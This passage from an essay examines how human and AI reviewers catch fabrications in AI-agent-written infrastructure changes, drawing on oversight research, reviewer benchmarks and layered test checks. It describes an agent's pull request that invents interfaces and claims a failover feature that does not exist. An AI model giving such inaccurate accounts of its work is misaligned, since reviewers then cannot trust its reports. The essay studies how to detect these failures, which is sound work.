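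Cloudflare says multiple engineers peer-reviewed the release, but its wording doesn't make entirely clear whether they reviewed the June change or the July one. If it was the June change, they missed a wrong reference in the change itself. If it was the July change, they saw the addition of a test location, which looked harmless because the mistake was in configuration from 38 days earlier. The `force_destroy` setting on a storage bucket carries the same risk, since a setting approved earlier can make a harmless-looking change destructive.

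If the shop's reviewer approved fault B, the permission rule could remain ineffective for years without causing an outage, which would at least reveal the mistake.

### Whether approval rules expect too much of people

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight assume abilities that people mostly lack. Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, such as those that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. Seven required "meaningful" oversight. From these, Green identified three expectations: the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice.

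The research Green reviews gives little support to any of them. People who can overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase their trust in recommendations that are wrong. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Green concludes that such rules give a false sense of security and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line staff who operate it. Organisations should instead have to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

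Only part of this applies to infrastructure code. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, and an agency may have adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than people do. A reviewer can look up `s3:DeleteObjects` in AWS's documentation, which doesn't require better judgement than the model's. Green's argument therefore applies more strongly to reviewers expected to notice errors by staying alert than to those with a specific fact to check. The warning about false security applies fully to a team that treats a drop from 10% to 9.0% as protection.

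The evidence on oversight is also less one-sided than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues call it mixed and cite studies in which operators identified errors by automated systems. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a system that Michigan used to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. An audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but human review probably prevented many false accusations, even though it missed many others.

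Another reply to Green is that an approval gate does more than detect errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes a person in an automated process can serve, including accepting responsibility, slowing the process down and stopping it in an emergency. An engineer who expects a colleague to read a change may check the agent's work more carefully before asking for review. This deterrent effect is plausible, but none of the studies described here measured it. It would weaken if engineers learned that their colleagues approve nearly everything.

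Reviewers also stop changes for reasons unrelated to errors. The shop's reviewer might refuse the pull request because another team is moving the database that week, or because a standby copy costs too much. Such refusals can be valuable, but they are about as likely to stop a sound change as one with a fabrication. They therefore raise both *d* and *g* and barely change the evidence an approval gives about fabrications.

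An approval gate may not make the reviewer morally responsible for the outcome. According to Sterz and colleagues, that responsibility depends on the same power, knowledge and self-control that make oversight effective. A reviewer who has two minutes and can't see the rest of the database block lacks much of the knowledge needed for either. People in similar positions seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

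Organisations may blame the person anyway. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The ship's navigation system let crew members transfer steering control without realising it, and the text showing which station had control was too small for them to notice. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to build a modified version of the system and install it on its destroyers. If someone deleted the shop's archive through fault B, the approval record would make the reviewer just as easy to identify. If that reviewer were punished, the next one would still have the same few minutes and the same unchecked permission rule.

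## What raises the chance of catching a fabrication

To catch an invented name, a reviewer has to read the line carefully and then either know that the name is false or look it up in the right place. A team has little control over what a reviewer knows, but it can direct attention to the right line, make a lookup more likely or have a machine do the lookup. Fabricated features, such as the false failover claim in fault D, need a different check, in which someone compares the claim with what the system does.

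### How many bugs AI reviewers catch

Many teams now have an AI system review each change before a person does. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 1,800 pull requests, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 1,000 came from open-source projects and 800 from two large private codebases at one company. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the merge, and people found the other half later.

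Each AI reviewer received the change, its description and a copy of the project, and listed its findings in order of severity. The researchers didn't tell the reviewer that there was a bug. A review counted as a success if one of its top five findings identified the bug.

| Model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
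| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The two Claude models are only five months apart, so these rates are rising quickly. A review by Opus 5 cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes.

The rates fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines (22.8%, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects). That difference in visibility explained only about a fifth of the drop. Across the open-source tasks, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. In the shop's pull request, neither fault B, the invented permission action, nor fault C, the invented firewall annotation, is visible in the changed lines.

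Across six leading models, 95.6% of the AI reviews opened the file with the bug, but only 56.2% identified it, so reviewers rarely missed the bug because they hadn't opened the file. Some of the failures resemble fault D. In a task from the testing tool Selenium, all the models approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated its intended behaviour. An AI reviewer could just as easily accept the shop's sentence about failover.

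The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. It also can't include bugs that nobody ever found, and fault B might be one of them. Yang and colleagues warn that results may differ for code that is mostly configuration.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both kinds of error. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly for failing a stricter set of tests. The models could read the project and run their own tests but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

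| Model and effort | Wrong patches stopped (of 55) | Correct patches stopped (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 (22%) | 2 (6%) |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 (36%) | 7 (20%) |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) |
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 (33%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) |

If the best of these rates applied to the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 100 of them with a fabrication, Opus would stop about 55 of the 100 and 51 of the other 900. The chance that an approved change contains a fabrication would fall from 10% to about 5%, compared with 9.0% after review by a person who catches 13.6% of fabrications.

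The true detection rate may be higher than the table shows. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting the patch may have been reasonable. Of the six patches where the request clearly did require it, Opus stopped five at medium and high effort. Six patches are too few to support a firm conclusion, and another model judged what the requests required after the results were in. Two of the paper's three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes a review gate of this kind, but their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does little to promote it.

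Of 290 AI reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments. A team that automatically merges whatever the AI reviewer passes would miss those warnings. A person who read the comments could act on them, and might judge the defect's importance differently.

### When the second model shares the first one's mistake

Adding an AI reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code. Suppose two reviewers each miss 45% of fabrications. If their misses are independent, about 20% of fabrications get past both (0.45 × 0.45), compared with 45% if they always miss the same ones, meaning their errors are fully correlated.

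A second model seems likely to miss invented interfaces, because the naming pattern that led an agent to write `s3:DeleteObjects` may also make the name look right to the second model. Zietsman (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside reference can only check the code against itself.

Zietsman planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and had models review each function five times. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap year rule, in every run. It did less well when the code broke a rule that only specialists would know. One function estimated interest rates with a method that bond markets don't use. In all five runs, Claude missed this, raised a different concern, and declared the function correct.

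The last experiment used four AI tools and five specialist rules. The table shows how many of the five runs caught each bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ships' identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
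| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the model had learned the rule. The fuel function had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude's output gave the swapped times as the official ones in all five runs. A model that has wrongly learned that `s3:DeleteObjects` is a real permission might confirm it just as confidently.

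These experiments are small, and Zietsman designed the bugs to test the argument. In an earlier run, the code comments accidentally stated the specialist rules. This gave Claude something to compare the code with, so Zietsman had to remove them to test what the model knew. Giving a reviewer the rule is therefore an obvious remedy, if the rule comes from a trustworthy source. A comment written by the coding agent may contain the same false belief as the code.

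A different model can help when it has information the first one lacks, as Gemini did with the fuel rule. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. The second model found at least one serious bug in 29 of them. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. The count is rough because 12 of the 29 cases came from a single pull request and some of the code had changed between the two reviews.

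In the benchmark, mixing models helped slightly less than repeating one model. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three reviews into one. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average detection rate from 57.3% to 60.8%, while three reviews by different models reached 59.8%. Either panel cost more than three times as much as a single review. The combining agent may have discarded some correct findings that only one model made, so the models' knowledge may have differed more than the result suggests.

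Running the same model again seems to add even less. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time. Relying on memory may also be harmful. In the same study, Opus had apparently seen many of Django's official fixes in training. When its reasoning drew on them, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews. Harder patches could explain part of the difference, but the result is a reason to make an AI reviewer look names up even when it seems to know them.

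For catching invented interfaces, looking names up matters more than which model does the review. A reviewer that has to look for `s3:DeleteObjects` in AWS's list of permission actions won't find it, even if it would otherwise have accepted the name. Two models that consult the same official list can still make the same mistake if the list is out of date or they both misread it, but such mistakes should be much rarer than those made without looking names up.

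### Whether an AI review helps the person who reads it

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in the open-source part of the benchmark. The figure follows from how they built it. People had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half:

50% + (50% × 0.642) = 82.1%

This assumes that people who read the AI's review would still catch everything they caught without it. An older experiment suggests they might not. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with 48 planted problems, some unaided and others starting from a review by GPT-4.

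GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and people working alone found a median of 50%. If the two had found problems independently, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50), although this mixes an average with a median. But people who started from GPT-4's review also found a median of 50%. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were minor, and they didn't save time.

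Developers who started from GPT-4's review tended to stay on the lines it mentioned. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who worked without it. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing people the AI's review only after they have done their own.

GPT-4 was much weaker than today's AI reviewers. In a third version of the experiment, people received a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem, and they typically kept every item on the list. A better AI review therefore improves the final result, but mostly because people keep what it lists. If the AI review misses fault C, the person who starts from it will probably spend less time on the lines around the annotation.

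A team could avoid some of this by having the AI reviewer list every name that no schema has checked, with the official page for each, instead of listing suspected bugs. In the shop's pull request, the list would have two entries, and the human reviewer would have a reason to look at both. Nobody appears to have tested such a list.

### Risk scores and checklists

Showing reviewers how risky each change is can also direct their attention. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues built a tool that scores a change's risk based on how experienced the author is, how often the files have changed and how many bugs they have had. In a 2024 experiment, 48 people reviewed changes to a Java library, 26 with the scores and 22 without.

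| | With risk scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of known defects found | 30% | 12% |
| People who found at least one | 13 of 26 | 5 of 22 |

The difference was statistically significant, though only in a one-sided test, which checked for improvement but not harm (*p* = 0.03). The researchers had wanted at least 106 participants. They also chose changes for which the scores were accurate, so the experiment shows what accurate scores can do. A score that wrongly marked a change as safe might make reviewers less careful.

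Scores based on history can miss invented names. A file of permission rules may have changed rarely and never caused a recorded bug, particularly if its errors are silent, so the tool would give fault B a low score. Even if the score were high, reading the rule more closely wouldn't expose `s3:DeleteObjects`, because the name looks plausible. A high score could still help by making the reviewer more willing to take a minute to look the name up.

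It's harder to say how much checklists help. Formal code inspections, which date from 1976, combined a checklist with in-person meetings and line-by-line reading. According to Yu and colleagues, inspections helped people find defects, but teams gradually gave them up because they were slow and cumbersome. Since the checklist was only one part of the procedure, the success of inspections doesn't show how much it contributed.

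The wording of a checklist probably matters a great deal. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a warning that the code contained a security flaw helped few of those who had missed the less familiar flaw. An item such as "Are the permissions secure?" resembles that warning because it raises a concern without specifying a check. "Find each permission action in AWS's list" is a specific task that reviewers can finish without first suspecting a problem. Doing it would expose fault B, but reviewers can tick the box without opening the list.

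### Approval according to risk

Teams that can't read every change carefully can reserve human review for the riskiest ones. Anthropic does this for Claude Code, which writes about 90% of its own code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a series of checks. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Further agents then look for bugs, vote on one another's findings and do a separate security review, and any open finding blocks the merge.

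A classifier then determines whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals, and changes to some files always need at least one. Anthropic staff use new features before customers do, and the team can quickly switch a feature off or undo a change. Osmani and colleagues call asking whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it.

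From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, but they come from a company's account of its own process and have no comparison group. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of undone changes would still have risen by a fifth. The share of undone changes also leaves out fabrications that never cause a visible failure, as do other counts of later problems.

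Meta reports similar results with a system that approves and merges simpler changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that automatically merged changes were undone a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. The system had selected those changes because they seemed safe, so the gap doesn't show that automatic review works better than human review.

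Whether this approach catches more fabrications depends on where they are. Suppose ten of 100 changes contain one. A reviewer who reads all 100 quickly and catches 26% will find 2.6 of them on average. If the reviewer instead spends the same time on the 20 riskiest changes and catches 80% of the fabrications there, the result depends on the classifier:

| Fabrications among the 20 riskiest changes | Fabrications caught |
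|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 6.4 |
| 6 of 10 | 4.8 |
| 3 of 10 | 2.4 |

With these assumed rates, concentrating review on the riskiest changes is better if they contain at least a third of the fabrications. A classifier would probably flag a change to permissions, but it could easily miss a single annotation in a manifest, even though it is the only thing supposed to put a firewall in front of the website.

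Fixed rules can make up for some of the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a project and where Claude may approve. The shop could require a person to approve every change to its Terraform files and manifests. Anthropic's course material *AI in the PR review loop* also tells teams to require approval from a code owner, someone the project lists as responsible for the files. For fault D, the code owner should be someone who knows whether the database has a standby copy.

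Fewer reviewers may come to know the code well enough to find a false claim about it surprising. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. A team can work that way if its tests cover what matters, but otherwise it may have no one left who would spot a false claim.

### Four checks for the shop's pull request

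The shop can expose all four faults before the change reaches customers by running checks on a test copy of its archive and database. These checks work even if nobody suspects a fault.

**The agent has to cite an official source for every external name**, including each resource type, argument, permission action and annotation. The schema check already verifies Terraform arguments and Kubernetes fields automatically, so it rejects fault A, the invented bucket argument. It doesn't catch the invented permission action or annotation, but the agent can't find a genuine entry for either.

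An agent may still cite a page that doesn't support the name, so a script or a person has to open the page. A script must check the page's list of actions, because a text search of the whole AWS page would find the DeleteObjects operation and wrongly confirm fault B.

**A linter for permission actions.** A linter is a program that checks code for known kinds of mistake. IAM Access Analyzer reports `s3:DeleteObjects` as a nonexistent action. The agent can then correct the rule:

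```
Action = ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"]
```

**A deletion that should fail.** Someone puts a worthless file in the test archive and tries to delete it with the shop application's permissions:

```
aws s3api delete-object --bucket order-archive-test --key probe.txt
```

The test passes if AWS blocks the deletion. If fault B is still in the rule, AWS deletes the file and the test fails. The tester should first run the command without the new rule to check that the deletion succeeds. Otherwise, the test might pass only because the application never had permission to delete anything. If the archive keeps old versions of files, the tester should also try to delete one of those.

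Unlike the linter, this test would also expose a rule that denied a real but wrong action, such as `s3:DeleteObjectTagging`.

**A failover drill.** Someone tells AWS to switch the test database to its standby copy:

```
aws rds reboot-db-instance --db-instance-identifier orders-test --force-failover
```

With fault D, AWS can't do this because there is no standby. After the agent adds `multi_az = true`, the drill should succeed, and the team can measure how long the website goes without its database.

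| Check | Faults it exposes |
|---|---|
| Reference for every external name | A, B and C |
| Linter for permission actions | B |
| Deletion that should fail | B |
| Failover drill | D |

Three checks expose fault B, so the shop would probably catch it even if one of them went wrong. Only one check exposes each of faults C and D. The shop could add a second check for fault C by running a harmless simulated attack, which the firewall should block.

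Zietsman's experiments provide some evidence for tests like these. Tests that described the required behaviour caught every planted bug, including the one that all four AI tools missed. But Zietsman knew what the bugs were when writing the tests, which a real team wouldn't. The shop can write tests without knowing the bugs by starting from what it requested. It asked for protection against deletion, a firewall and failover, so the team can try to delete something, attack the site and make the database fail over.

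A person should decide what these tests check, even if an agent writes them. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by models had blind spots similar to those in the models' own code.

The reviewer still has several things to judge after all the checks pass:

- The permission rule stops the shop's application from deleting files, but an administrator or the deployment pipeline may still be able to. Someone has to decide whether that is what "protects the order archive" was supposed to mean.
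- The firewall may block a simulated attack and also block some customers, depending on its rules.
- A standby database costs more money, and the shop may prefer a slower recovery.
- The description may contain a promise that nobody has turned into a test.

The last item matters most for catching fabrications. The reviewer can go through the description one claim at a time and ask which check demonstrated it, which takes a few minutes for three claims. The reviewer doesn't need to know how failover works to notice a claim without a check.

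### One hundred fabrications

To illustrate how layers of checks can work together, suppose 100 changes each contain one fabrication, and schema checks and linters catch 60 of them. The other 40 then go to an AI reviewer, behaviour tests and a human reviewer, each of which would catch half of the 40 if it worked alone. All of these rates are assumptions.

If the three layers miss fabrications independently, each one halves the number left, from 40 to 20, then 10, then 5.

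Now suppose 20 of the 40 are easy to catch and 20 are hard. Each layer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each layer alone would still catch half of the 40 (18 easy and 2 hard), but 18 of the 20 left after the first layer are hard. In the worst case, all three layers catch the same 20.

| Fabrications left after | Independent misses | Mostly the same misses | Exactly the same misses |
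|---|---|---|---|
| Schema checks and linters | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI reviewer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Behaviour tests | 10 | 16.4 | 20 |
| Human reviewer | 5 | 14.6 | 20 |

When the layers mostly miss the same cases, almost three times as many fabrications reach the live system as when their misses are independent. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal this difference, because each layer detects 50% of fabrications in all three columns. A team can measure the overlap only by giving every layer the same known fabrications and recording which ones each layer misses.

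In the middle column, the human reviewer receives 16.4 fabrications and catches only 1.8, or 11%. The rate is low because the earlier layers have removed the easy cases. The same reviewer would have caught half of the original 40.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind would make little difference to the hard cases, but adding a layer that uses different information would help much more. Suppose the 20 hard cases consist of ten invented names, like faults B and C, and ten fabricated features, like fault D. If the AI reviewer has to look up every name, and so catches 90% of the invented names instead of 10%, the number of fabrications missed falls from 14.6 to 8.1. About 7.3 of those are fabricated features, which looking up names doesn't catch.

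If the team also bases its behaviour tests on what was promised in the request, and those tests catch 90% of the fabricated features, about 1.6 of the original 100 fabrications remain. The human reviewer is no more skilled or attentive than before, and still catches only 10% of the hard cases.
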